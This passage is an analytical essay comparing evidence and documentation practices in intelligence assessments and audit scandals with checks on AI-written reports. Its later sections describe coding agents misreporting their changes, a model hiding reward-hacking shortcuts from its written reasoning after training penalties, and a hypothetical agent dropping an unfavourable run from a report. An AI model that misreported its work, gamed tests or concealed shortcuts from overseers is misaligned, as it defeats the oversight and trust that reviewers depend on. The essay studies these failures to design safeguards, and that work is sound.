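- Putin was counting on Trump to win the Republican nomination. The House Intelligence Committee's Republican staff raised this possibility, according to The Daily Signal's *How Obama Admin Turned ‘Unverifiable’ Report Into Russiagate Dynamite*. The CIA obtained the information in July 2016, the month of the party conventions, so the timing is plausible. But "victory" would then apparently mean the nomination in one half of the sentence and the election in the other.

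The CIA's reviewers checked the raw intelligence and found that the report had reproduced the clause accurately and that the first reading fitted the original best. They also didn't dispute the report's quality. *Tulsi Gabbard and John Ratcliffe Reveal Putin “Was Counting on” a Trump*, a post on the blog emptywheel, makes this last point against critics of the assessment.

The House staff were much harsher. They said the judgment rested on "one opinion about a text fragment with uncertain meaning", and questioned how the informant could have known what Putin was thinking. They had reviewed all the raw reports that the director of national intelligence said the assessment cited, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Background on Development of the 2017 HPSCI Majority Staff Report* (2025). The CIA's reviewers partly agreed with their criticism, writing that the analysts should probably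 have been clearer about the uncertainty over how the information was acquired.

The fragment therefore gives some support to the view that Putin preferred Trump, but it doesn't justify high confidence, which under the assessment's annex generally required good information from multiple sources. The NSA's moderate confidence fit the evidence better, and the CIA's reviewers thought so too.

### What the 2017 assessment left out

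The clearest failure was incompleteness. In one case the analysts cited part of a credible report that supported the judgments about democracy and Clinton, but left out a part that conflicted with the judgment about Trump. The analysts also didn't cite a small number of other credible reports suggesting that Putin didn't much mind who won, so an official who looked up every endnote could have missed them.

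The assessment's endnotes cited 173 intelligence reports and 74 public sources, and the CIA's reviewers thought it was more rigorous than most such assessments. One prominent sentence depended on a single ambiguous clause, but the number of citations could make it look as well supported as the rest of the document.

The missing safeguard was time for people with access to argue about the evidence. John Brennan, the CIA director in 2016, had tightly restricted access to the central report, and most of the other participants first saw it at the only coordination meeting, on 19 December. The main authors had less than a week to write the draft. The CIA's reviewers said the rush probably led those checking the draft to focus on precise wording and sourcing and neglect larger problems with the argument. Critics who see documentation as ritual would expect something close to this.

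The FBI insisted on including the dossier by Christopher Steele, the former British intelligence officer. The CIA's deputy director for analysis warned Brennan that using it in any form risked "the credibility of the entire paper". The agency heads put a two-page summary in an annex, with a note that the analysts had not used it to reach their conclusions. But the fourth bullet supporting the "aspired" judgment in the main text referred to the annex, so a reader would naturally take the dossier as evidence despite the note.

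### Why the reviews disagree

In its 2020 report, *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, the Senate Intelligence Committee had reached a much more favourable verdict. It found no significant problems with the analysts' methods and considered the different confidence levels justified and properly presented. Every analyst the committee interviewed about the drafting denied any political pressure to reach a particular conclusion.

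The disagreement is partly about emphasis. The Senate committee asked whether the assessment as a whole was sound, while the CIA's reviewers concentrated on one judgment, though they also called the overall assessment defensible. The two also disagree about whether Steele's material was used in the body of the assessment. The committee wrote that it was not, but the CIA's reviewers and the House staff both found a reference to it there. The committee may have meant that the analysts didn't rely on the material, but a reader would still want to know about the reference, which the committee's wording leaves out.

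Politics makes all of these reviews harder to evaluate, so the findings that went against their sponsors' interests deserve extra weight. Richard Burr, the Senate committee's Republican chairman, released its report jointly with its senior Democrat (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Senate Intel Releases New Report on Intel Community Assessment of Russian Interference*, 2020). The CIA review, ordered by a Trump appointee, backed the analysts' reading of the fragment. Pentchoukov (2025) reports that even the House staff found most of the assessment's judgments sound, although they thought the one about Trump broke six analytic standards.

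The government's public account went well beyond those findings. When Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, released the House report in July 2025, she accused Obama's team of knowingly producing a false assessment. ODNI's *New Evidence Uncovers Obama-Directed Creation of False Intelligence Report* (2025) called this a "treasonous conspiracy". Some of ODNI's evidence doesn't support that accusation. For example, it cited an unpublished intelligence brief stating that Russia had not affected the vote count. A country can try to help a candidate without changing the count, so the brief is little evidence of what Putin wanted.

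The House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Response to DNI Gabbard’s Claims on Russian Election Interference in 2016* (2025) called the accusation of treason baseless. In a reply quoted in Fox News' *Trump slams Brennan and Comey as they may face criminal charges*, Brennan and James Clapper, Obama's director of national intelligence, said every serious review had confirmed that Russia's campaign was intended to help Trump. That claim is also too strong, because the House staff rejected that conclusion after a long review. DiResta (2025) makes a more careful defence in *Retconning ‘Russiagate’*, arguing that the CIA review criticised how the agencies reached the conclusion but did not refute it.

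The dispute has reached prosecutors. In September 2026, Brennan received a subpoena to testify before a grand jury in Florida, and he was also a target of a separate investigation into whether he lied to Congress in 2023, according to ABC News' *Ex-CIA Director John Brennan issued subpoena in Trump "grand conspiracy" investigation* (2026). He denies lying. Future officials may be more careful with a weak source if they know investigators could read their emails ten years later, but they may also put less in writing.

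### Arthur Andersen and Enron

The intelligence inquiries could read the original reports, but staff at the auditor Arthur Andersen destroyed large quantities of paper and computer files when its client Enron, a Texas energy company, began to collapse in October 2001. The Supreme Court described these events in its 2005 decision in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*.

Andersen's own experts had concluded that Enron's treatment of some of its partnerships broke accounting rules. By 9 October an Andersen lawyer had noted that an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was highly probable. Over the next two weeks she and others reminded staff to follow the firm's policy on keeping documents. On 23 October David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit, told his whole team to follow the policy, and heavy shredding followed. The shredding continued until the SEC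 served Andersen with a subpoena on 8 November. The next day Duncan's secretary told staff to stop.

The policy called for one central file containing only information relevant to supporting the firm's work. It also prohibited destroying anything related to threatened litigation, but staff destroyed papers anyway. A firm that followed the first part could keep every document its audit opinion cited and throw away drafts, internal objections and awkward emails. Every cross-reference in the file would still work, and an investigator could check existence and support, but much of the evidence needed to check completeness would be gone.

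Auditors had no firm duty to keep contrary evidence, and no law clearly covered destroying evidence before a subpoena arrived. At the time, one of the main federal laws made it a crime to corruptly persuade someone else to destroy evidence for an official proceeding. Prosecutors charged Andersen as a firm under that law, and a jury convicted it in June 2002. Andersen stopped auditing listed companies that August.

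The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction three years later. The judge's instructions allowed the jury to convict even if Andersen's staff had honestly believed they were acting lawfully, and didn't require a link between the shredding and any particular proceeding. The decision didn't establish that the shredding was innocent. It also came much too late to save the firm, which had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, most of whom had never worked on Enron.

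### The criminal law after 2002

Congress didn't wait for the appeal. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which it passed in July 2002, closed much of the gap in two ways:

- Anyone who knowingly destroys, alters or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years. The law also covers someone who acts in anticipation of an investigation that hasn't started.
- An auditor of a listed company who knowingly and wilfully fails to keep audit papers for five years can go to prison for up to 10 years. The SEC then required firms to keep them for seven years, including papers that conflict with the auditor's final conclusions.

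The same act created the PCAOB. In the deterrence condition, the prison terms Congress set raised L, the loss from getting caught, and the regular inspections raised p, the chance of getting caught.

Deciding how heavily to penalize a whole firm is harder. Andersen's collapse left four very large accounting firms, and prosecutors have reason to hesitate before closing another. In 2005 KPMG admitted wrongdoing over tax shelters and agreed to pay $456 million, and the government deferred prosecution. The threat of destroying a firm may not deter its partners much if they don't expect prosecutors to carry it out.

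### Rewriting the file for the inspector

Inspections gave auditors a new reason to cheat. Before 2002, an auditor with a thin file might never have had to show it to a regulator. After that, an inspector could ask for it and criticise the firm in a report. Some auditors responded by improving the file after the audit was over.

In December 2016 the PCAOB fined Deloitte's Brazilian firm $8 million, then its largest penalty. The firm had issued a false audit report on the airline Gol's 2010 accounts. Before a PCAOB inspection in 2012, partners and staff altered the working papers, and some later gave false testimony. The PCAOB uncovered this in the enforcement investigation that followed. It punished twelve former partners and employees, and the firm admitted that it had failed to cooperate with the inspection and the investigation.

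An altered file has a false date, but it can pass the checks on existence and support because somebody wrote the document to fit the conclusion. If R.O., the auditor of Corrie Pumps, wrote a convincing defence of the $130,000 allowance in 2027 and dated it January 2026, an inspector reading C-3 might find nothing wrong with it. The missing safeguard in Brazil was a record that staff couldn't change without leaving a trace, kept by someone who didn't answer to the partner in charge.

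KPMG's American firm had been doing badly in PCAOB inspections and wanted better results. Between 2015 and 2017 it obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, through people it had hired from the regulator and one who still worked there. Senior partners then arranged for staff to review and revise working papers for some of those audits after KPMG had issued its opinions.

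The leak defeated the purpose of sampling. Suppose a firm has 1,000 audits, 300 of them weak, and inspectors choose 50. If the firm doesn't know which 50, it has to improve most of its work to get a good result. With the list, it can fix only the 15 or so weak files that inspectors will open. The inspectors will then find no weak files, but investors in the roughly 285 other companies with weak audits will be no safer.

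The scheme ended in February 2017, when someone inside KPMG reported it and the firm told the regulators. In June 2019 KPMG agreed to pay the SEC $50 million and admitted the facts. The SEC also found that auditors, including partners, had cheated on internal training exams, some of which covered accounting rules they had to apply. Some auditors lowered the pass mark by changing a setting on the exam server, and at times passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers correct.

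### Forged minutes at Carillion's auditor

KPMG's British firm audited Carillion, a British construction and public services company that collapsed in January 2018. Before the collapse, inspectors from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the British audit regulator, examined the audit of Carillion's 2016 accounts. KPMG staff wrote minutes of meetings for the inspection and gave them to the inspectors as records made during the audit. Staff also misled inspectors about an earlier audit of Regenersis, a technology company.

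KPMG discovered the misconduct in internal investigations and reported it to the FRC. In July 2022 a tribunal fined the firm £14.4 million, reduced from £20 million because it had reported the problem, cooperated and made admissions. The tribunal fined Peter Meehan, the partner in charge of the Carillion audit, £250,000 and excluded him from the profession for ten years. Three of his former colleagues also received fines and bans. The most junior member of the team received a severe reprimand but no fine.

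The fine was about 0.6 per cent of the firm's yearly revenue of roughly £2.4 billion, so it can't have hurt the business much. The ban hurt Meehan far more in proportion. Penalties on individuals probably deter this kind of cheating better, since they fall on the person who decides to write false minutes.

In 2023 the FRC fined KPMG another £21 million for failures in the Carillion audits themselves, separate from the forgery. Honest answers to the inspectors' questions about those audits might have exposed some of the weaknesses before the company failed.

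Heavier penalties for weak audit files can increase the incentive to alter them. Suppose inspectors will open a partner's weak file next week, and she expects to lose $200,000 in pay when they do. Altering the file would cost her $2 million if anyone found out, but she puts the chance of that at 5 per cent. The expected cost of altering it is therefore $100,000, half of what she would lose by leaving it alone. Doubling the penalty for weak files would give her even more reason to alter it. At the original penalty, raising the chance of detection to 15 per cent would remove the incentive, because the expected cost of altering the file would rise to $300,000.

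Regulators can raise the chance of detecting altered audit files with software that records every change and with direct questions to junior staff. A shorter deadline for closing the file also helps.

### The failures nobody found

These cases came to light because American troops did not find the weapons they searched for in Iraq, a new administration had a strong interest in reopening the 2017 assessment, Enron and Carillion went bankrupt, and somebody at KPMG in the United States spoke up. There will probably be no investigation if an auditor alters a file skilfully, the client stays in business and no colleague reports it. The misconduct over the 2014 Regenersis audit stayed hidden for years, until KPMG began looking into its own work.

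The known cases probably overrepresent large companies, famous disputes and clumsy forgeries. They also leave out successes. If a reviewer in 2002 had stopped another agency from relying on a different fabricator, there would have been no war to explain, so no commission would have recorded what the reviewer did.

Hindsight distorts how investigators judge the cases that do come to light. Investigators who know that Curveball lied can search the records for every warning about him, and those warnings look obvious once collected. Suppose intelligence officers raise doubts about fifty informants in a year and only five are lying. An inquiry into any of the five will find that someone ignored a warning, but an agency that dropped all fifty would lose forty-five honest sources. To judge whether the analysts were unreasonable in 2002, an investigator would also need to know how often similar warnings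 had turned out to be wrong, which can't be learned from an inquiry into a single failure.

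## Tests of AI-written reports against their evidence

Researchers can study AI-written reports by the thousand without waiting for a failure, and can often rerun the code behind a statement to check the result. They can therefore measure error rates of a kind that outsiders don't have for intelligence assessments or most audits.

### Grading the statements in Kosmos reports

Edison Scientific's Kosmos is an AI research system that takes a dataset and a research question, works for up to 12 hours and writes up what it finds. An average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers, according to *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025). Each statement in its reports cites a paper or a notebook (a file of analysis code and its results). This is close to GAO's practice of linking every sentence to its evidence.

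Mitchener and colleagues measured accuracy using 102 statements from three reports that they considered representative. They sorted the statements into those about the data, those about the scientific literature, and those that combined the two in an interpretation, called synthesis. Expert scientists then tried to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it in published work. They marked it "supported" if they succeeded and "refuted" if they got a different result.

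| Type of statement | Accurate | Count | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 | 74–92% |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 | 64–92% |
| Synthesis | 57.9% | 11 of 19 | 36–77% |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 | 71–86% |

(The counts and intervals are calculations from the published percentages.)

The intervals are probably too narrow, because statements from the same report often depend on the same analysis. The experts could answer "unsure" at first. If a statement was badly worded or lacked information, the team clarified it and asked for a definite answer. This may have made Kosmos's results look slightly better, since an ordinary reader would have seen only the unclear version.

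A typical discovery in a Kosmos report consists of about 25 claims. At 79.4 per cent accuracy, about five would be wrong. If errors were independent, the chance that all 25 were right would be about 0.3 per cent. Some of the errors might not affect the conclusion, but a reader can't tell which ones do without checking.

Synthesis statements did worst, although they can have good links. In one run, Kosmos analysed chemicals in the brains of mice whose bodies had cooled. Its figures for the 15 most important chemicals almost exactly matched those of the human scientists who had collected the data. But Kosmos concluded that the brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA rather than making new ones. The data showed only how much of each chemical was present at one moment, and Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that this can't establish how fast the brain was making it. The Tolm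 forecast also went beyond its evidence, since neither of its sources mentioned submarines.

Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos does badly on interpretation because it tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable. The experts also noticed that Kosmos made claims that were too strong.

### What the experts didn't see

The experts worked without the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, so they tested whether its statements were true rather than whether the citations supported them. A statement could be true even if its notebook showed something else, and an expert who chose a different statistical method could refute a statement that its notebook fully supported.

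Hiding the code avoided the risk that an expert would repeat a mistake in it. But it also means that the 82.1 per cent figure for literature does not measure how many citations were correct. To measure that, someone would have to confirm that each cited paper exists and compare it with the sentence that cites it.

The experts also did not test completeness. Each discovery draws on eight or nine of the roughly 200 tasks that Kosmos gives its agents in a run. A reader can follow the links to those tasks, but one of the other tasks might have produced a contrary result.

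Mitchener and colleagues used a different kind of check for the claim that, in Alzheimer's disease, a group of proteins starts to decline faster at a certain stage. They gave the dataset and the claim to Kosmos's own data analysis agent five times, and it supported the claim each time. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on a lucky run, but weaker evidence that the method is right, because the agent may repeat the same questionable choice. A separate calculation with another method is more reassuring, because it put the change at nearly the same point.

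### Descriptions of code changes

A coding agent often submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change to a program with a written description for the reviewer. The evidence for the description is the code diff, so researchers can check one against the other on a large scale. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compares descriptions with diffs in 23,247 pull requests by five agents.

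They scored each description from 0 to 1. Forty per cent of the score depended on whether the diff contained the kinds of file that the description mentioned, 30 per cent on whether the description's length suited the amount of changed code, and 30 per cent on whether its wording suited the type of task. They classed any description that scored below 0.61 as highly inconsistent.

Suppose an agent writes that it fixed a data loader and added tests, but the diff contains no test files. If the description gets full marks for length and wording but none for files, it scores 0.6 and the method flags it. If the agent had instead added tests that can never fail, the description could still score 1.

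The method flagged 406 descriptions, or 1.7 per cent, but this figure is rough and probably too low. Two of the researchers had read 600 pull requests and agreed closely on which descriptions were misaligned with the code. The method found only 55 per cent of those descriptions, and about a quarter of the ones it flagged were ones the researchers had not judged clearly misaligned.

The researchers also sorted 432 descriptions that were partly or wholly misaligned. The three commonest faults were these:

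- The description claimed changes that the agent hadn't made (45.4 per cent).
- It left out significant changes (22.0 per cent).
- It was unfinished or consisted of stock phrases (18.8 per cent).

Some of the claims in the first group were probably plans. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". An agent that describes a change before making it, and then fails to make it, leaves a record like an audit step initialled in advance. Both an abandoned draft and a false claim about finished work mislead the reader, but they need different remedies.

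The second group is harder for a reviewer to notice. An agent might truthfully say that it made the loader faster, but not mention that it also removed a check for corrupted files. The diff shows the removal because it lists every change, so a reviewer who reads all of it can check the agent's description for completeness much more easily than an official can check an intelligence report.

The agents' rates ranged from 0.4 per cent for Devin to 8.7 per cent for GitHub Copilot. Only 220 of the pull requests came from Claude Code, too few for a reliable rate. Agents have changed a great deal since the study came out in January 2026, so its ranking is of little use now.

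Reviewers accepted 28 per cent of the flagged pull requests and 80 per cent of the others. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. Reviewers may have rejected flagged pull requests because they distrusted the descriptions or because the code was unfinished. They still accepted 115 of them, and those descriptions may mislead anyone who later reads them to find out what changed.

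*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) measured how closely descriptions resembled their diffs. Agents scored slightly higher than human programmers, averaging 0.94 against 0.93 on one measure of similarity in meaning. But a high score doesn't show that a description is true, because "all 212 tests pass" and "two of the 212 tests fail" are also very similar. Gong and colleagues tried a similar kind of measure with a different model. It flagged 60 per cent of all the pull requests, and on the 600 that they had read, only 8 per cent of its warnings were correct.

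Neither study could check a claim about test results, because that takes the run log as well as the diff.

### Invented sources in a Deloitte report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the IT system that enforces conditions on welfare payments. The review was a consulting job, so the audit rules on working papers didn't apply. People did most of the work, but AI tools handled the citations.

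The department published the 237-page report in 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that it cited a book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor there. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). The report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

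A journalist sent the department a list of errors, which is among the emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released. Two of them show the difference between a source that doesn't exist and one that doesn't support the statement:

- The report cited a book by Crawford on the welfare agency Centrelink on five different pages, and gave page numbers within the book. Crawford confirmed that she had never written it, although she had written blog posts with similar titles.
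- The report cited an article by Terry Carney to justify a principle of software design. The article exists, in the journal and issue that the report named, but it has a different title. According to the journalist, it actually argues against placing excessive conditions on welfare.

A library search would expose the first error in a minute. It might miss the second, because a checker would find an article by Carney in the right issue and could assume that someone had copied the title carelessly. The checker would have to read the article to discover that it didn't support the sentence.

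In a letter to the Department of Finance that September, Deloitte (2025) said staff had used AI tools at the end of the job to complete and format the citations and to shorten a summary of a court case. One of the tools used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which are now very old models. Staff had reviewed the results and corrected some errors but missed others. In an apology six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) admitted that it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

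The employment department had agreed to let Deloitte use AI to analyse computer code. It complained that Deloitte had never disclosed that AI caused the false citations, and asked Deloitte to refund the last instalment of the fee. Deloitte refunded A$97,587 of a A$440,000 contract, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025).

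Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a full review, and the firm delivered a corrected report on 26 September. In the accompanying letter, Deloitte said it had added a disclosure about the AI tool for code analysis, but it listed none about the tools that had completed the citations. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had to replace the report again in February 2026 to make further corrections, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

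### Citations that came after the statement

Deloitte said the corrections didn't affect its findings or recommendations. This is plausible, because much of the review concerned code and operating rules, and some of the false citations may have been garbled versions of works that staff had used. But if a writer can remove a source without changing the sentence it supported, the reader has reason to doubt that the sentence ever depended on it.

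The same doubt can arise when every citation is correct. Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent why a program crashed overnight. The agent writes that the computer ran out of memory, a common cause, and only then searches the run log for something to cite. It links to a memory warning logged at 2.14 a.m. The warning exists and fits the statement, so the link passes the checks on existence and support. But the agent didn't base its conclusion on the warning, and in a log of 50,000 lines it might have found an equally good line to cite for a network fault or a full disk.

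Such a link should persuade a reader less the more often the agent would have found one for a false statement. Suppose the engineer begins with even odds that memory was the cause. If the agent would find a suitable line 95 per cent of the time when memory was the cause and 80 per cent of the time when it wasn't, finding one raises the probability only from 50 to 54 per cent. If the 80 per cent were instead 5 per cent, the probability would rise to 95 per cent.

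Adding a citation after writing a claim does little harm when one source can settle the matter. If an agent writes from memory that a library's current version is 4.2 and then links to the official release page, the reader can confirm the number there. The order matters more for explanations and forecasts, where a determined search will usually turn up support for either side. It also matters to anyone trying to correct a mistake, because fixing the cited source won't help if the agent relied on something else.

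Human analysts also look for sources after making up their minds. But with an AI system, a researcher can test what a statement depended on by removing the memory warning from the log and asking the question again. If the agent still names memory as the cause, the warning probably wasn't necessary to its conclusion. If the answer changes, the warning mattered, at least in that run. The researcher would need to run each version several times, since the same model can give different answers to the same question.

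Kosmos reduces this problem by running its analyses before it writes its reports. But it writes the reports from summaries of those analyses, so it can still choose a convenient story first and then select notebooks to support it.

### What a model writes about its own conduct

An easier way to learn how a model reached its conclusion is to ask it, or read the reasoning many models write before they answer. Both can help, but recent results show that the account can differ greatly from what the model actually did.

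OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early method for training models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives results for a version of GPT-5 on five tests of hallucination, meaning made-up statements:

| | Model admitted making something up | Model didn't admit it |
|---|---|---|
| It had made something up | 39.2% | 2.9% |
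| It hadn't | 11% | 42.2% |

(The four figures add up to about 95 per cent.)

The model flagged about 93 per cent of the statements it had invented, but about 22 per cent of the statements it flagged were not invented. That share would be much higher in ordinary use if the model invented statements less often than it did in these tests. For example, if 20 of a report's 1,000 statements were invented, then at the same rates the model would correctly flag 19 of them and wrongly flag about 200 others. A checker would have to investigate more than ten statements for each real invention.

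A model also can't confess to a mistake that it doesn't recognise, so this method might catch an agent that skipped the tests but would be less useful against the overconfident interpretations in Kosmos's reports.

Training can also make a model's account less honest. In October 2026 Google described a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning a good score without properly doing the task, for example by writing code that recognises the test questions and returns the expected answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes, gives three results:

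- Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning.
- Features associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common in its solutions.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 89 of them. If shortcuts rose by 26 per cent, it would take 126 by the end and mention about 80, so the number it left unmentioned would rise from 11 to about 46. Someone who counted only suspicious words in the reasoning would have seen a 61 per cent fall and probably concluded that the training was working.

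In a comparable run with the model's reasoning hidden from the training process, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that the penalty on the reasoning made the model stop mentioning them in the other run. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. In terms of the deterrence condition, the penalty discouraged the model from mentioning shortcuts more than from taking them. Regulators who punish weak audit files without checking for altered ones create a similar incentive.

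It was one small run, so the exact figures may not apply to other models. A misleading account can also have causes other than a penalty on the reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments on openly available models with a different penalty, for straying far from how they wrote before the training. The models learned to take shortcuts, but their reasoning described solving the problem properly. Perhaps it was easier for them to keep writing in the old way than to describe the shortcuts.

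Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a test of this ability than any other model current in October 2026. The test didn't exist when Google released the model, so nobody knew this at the time. A model with more control could presumably leave out more of what a reader wants to know, but the ability is not evidence that it does.

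An admission in a model's account is therefore worth following up, but the absence of one is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. A checker who relied on the reasoning in Google's run would have missed about one shortcut in nine at the start and more than one in three at the end. The PCAOB similarly lets auditors use answers from a company's staff but requires other evidence as well. For the claim that all 212 tests pass, the equivalent of the bank statement is a run log that the computer recorded and the agent could not edit.

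## Applying these practices to AI-written technical reports

An agent that can't edit its run log can still choose which parts to cite, so its report can mislead a reader even if every link is sound.

### A misleading report with perfect links

Suppose a weather company asks an AI agent to test a new way of training the model that forecasts the next day's temperature. The agent reports:

> The new training method cut the average forecast error by 3.1 per cent, from 2.58 degrees to 2.50.¹ The new figure is an average over five training runs (2.49, 2.50, 2.50, 2.50 and 2.51).²

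Training involves chance, so repeated runs differ slightly. Endnote 1 links to the code diff and to the script that calculates the average, and endnote 2 links to the five run logs. An engineer opens them all and finds that the diff contains the new method, the logs contain the five figures, and the script averages the figures correctly.

But the agent had made six runs. The sixth ended with an error of 2.92 degrees, and the agent left it out.

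| | Five runs | All six runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 2.50 | 2.57 |
| Improvement on 2.58 | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| Standard error of the average | 0.003 | 0.07 |

The standard error roughly measures how much the average would vary if the agent repeated the whole set of runs. With five runs, the average gain is 0.08 degrees, about 25 times the standard error, and looks beyond doubt. With six, it is 0.01 degrees, a seventh of the standard error, which is no real evidence that the method helps.

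The sixth run is also the most useful result for deciding whether to adopt the method. A company might still want the method if it can train several models and discard the bad ones, but probably not if it trains one model every night and uses it the next morning.

Most of the human practices would not have exposed the omission. These endnotes lead a reader to the right items, as ODNI's do. An FBI agent could sign the Woods form because every statement has a supporting document. A GAO referencer checking one sentence at a time might well approve both.

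The PCAOB's rule on contradictory information would have exposed the omission most directly, because an auditor in the agent's position would have had to put the sixth log in the file and explain it. But only readers with access to the file would have seen it. Under ODNI's Directive 203, an analyst who considered the sixth run significant should have mentioned it in the report itself. A company could sensibly combine the two by requiring the agent to keep the log of every run and state in the report how many runs it made.

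Those rules work only if the agent follows them. Another audit practice is to describe the rule for selecting items instead of listing them, which helps a checker even when the agent is careless or dishonest. If the agent had to write "all runs of this script from 1 to 3 December", the engineer could apply that description to the computer's own records and count six runs.

The sixth run might have failed for an innocent reason, such as a corrupted data file. The PCAOB lets auditors discard contradictory information that turns out to be wrong, but there is little reason to let an agent do the same. Keeping one more log takes almost no effort, and the agent can explain in a sentence why it excluded the run.

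### Who writes the log

The engineer can count six runs only if all six are on record. If the agent keeps the log itself, it can delete the bad run or never record it. Auditors have the same worry about a bank statement that the client supplies as a PDF, because the client could have altered it.

The company could instead have its scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to computers, keep a register of runs. The scheduler would add an entry before each run starts and another when it ends, and the agent would have no permission to change either. Each entry could include a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the previous entry's contents. If someone altered or deleted an entry, the fingerprint in the next one would no longer match, unless they could also rewrite every later entry.

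A separate log still has limits. An agent could write a one-line program that prints "212 tests passed" without running any tests, and the log would record those words accurately. The checker therefore needs the results from the test program itself. The agent might also make the sixth run on a computer outside the scheduler's control. The register is independent only of the agent, so a company that wanted to mislead a customer could edit its own records unless an outsider held a copy of the fingerprints.

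### What transfers with little change

ODNI's preference for the most original source works well for AI-written technical reports. The agent should link to the log of each run, not to a summary table it wrote afterwards.

A link to "the training script" could lead to a different script next week. Version control software gives each saved version of the code its own identifier, so the agent can link to the version that ran. It needs to identify the data just as precisely. A company should probably keep these records for as long as anyone uses the resulting program. ODNI's one-year minimum could be too short, while the PCAOB's seven years would be excessive for many small changes.

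**Dated additions.** If the agent finds a mistake after sending a report, it should add a dated correction and leave the original in place. METR (2026) did something similar when it reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report. It published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences.

**Contrary results.** Agents can keep far more contrary results than people do. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that the alternatives an analyst considered should accompany the finished report but usually don't, and proposes using AI to record every step in a log that others can search and audit. Finding what matters in such a log is difficult. An agent might make 300 exploratory runs before the six that count, and a list of all 306 would help the reader very little. If the agent has to register which runs will count before it starts them, a checker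 can compare the report with that short list.

**Random checks.** Software can easily check that every link exists and redo every calculation, so people can spend their time checking a random sample for support and completeness. They should draw some of the sample from the register, because a sample drawn only from the agent's report could not include the sixth run.

### What needs changing

The PCAOB's test is whether an experienced outsider could understand the file. A company can run this test by giving the support file to another AI system, without the original conversation, and asking it to reproduce the figure of 2.50.

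But a capable AI checker might pass a file that leaves out necessary details. Like a veteran audit partner, it could guess a missing setting, get 2.50 and not mention the gap, so the company should require it to list everything it had to assume. The file could also be clear to an AI but not to a person. An engineer should be able to follow the evidence for the main conclusions within an hour.

Reproducing the result would not reliably reveal the bad run either. If one run in six fails, a checker who makes five new runs has about a 40 per cent chance of seeing no failure.

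Source descriptors need to change more. In *A Spy's Guide to Running AI*, former intelligence officers O'Neil, Lawler and Mears argue that generative AI should be managed like a human source. They think the most dangerous source is one who convincingly tells people what they want to hear. That is a good reason to quote the agent's instructions in the descriptor, as ODNI's sample for generative AI does, because the instructions can show what the user wanted to hear. An agent told to "show that the new method works" may write a different report from one told to "find out whether the new method works".

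A track record is harder to use for a model than for an informant, because a developer can replace a model overnight and the old version's record may not apply to the new one. Records also need to be specific to the type of statement, since Kosmos was much more accurate at analysing data than at interpreting the results. Besides the details that ODNI already asks for, a useful descriptor might give the model's error rate on similar statements and list anything in the report that someone has checked.

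Independent referencing catches fewer errors when the writer and the checker have the same faults. Suppose an agent gets 10 of 100 statements wrong. A checker that misses a fifth of the errors would leave 2 in the report. A second copy of the agent's model might accept the same bad arguments and miss four-fifths of the errors, leaving 8. The second copy had no part in the work, so it would meet GAO's requirement that the referencer be independent of the audit, but its approval would be much weaker evidence that the report is correct than the first checker's.

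Checking the report with a different developer's model should help, though the two models may have learned from much of the same text. The company could also hide the writer's explanation from the checker, or have the checker repeat the calculation by another method. The company can measure how well these measures work by planting known errors in drafts and counting how many the checker misses. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the miss rate for natural errors could be higher.

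### Liability and retraining instead of careers

An auditor who signs for work she didn't do can lose her job and her licence, and in some cases go to prison. None of these penalties applies to an AI agent, so its loss from getting caught, as used in the deterrence condition, is hard to define.

One possible substitute is liability for the firm that deploys the agent. The firm chooses the agent, sets its instructions and decides whether to keep a register that the agent can't edit. It is therefore well placed to prevent false statements, and the threat of damages gives it a reason to. Liability can also encourage a firm to look for honest mistakes. Audit regulators already fine firms for what their staff do.

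The main objection is that liability won't help with reports that stay inside a company. If the weather company adopts a useless training method, it is the main victim and has nobody to sue except perhaps the agent's developer. Customers who receive a report have to find out about the sixth run before they can claim anything, and a large firm may treat the occasional payment as a cost of business. A firm might also protect itself by making an engineer sign every report, but her signature will mean very little if she has forty to sign in a day.

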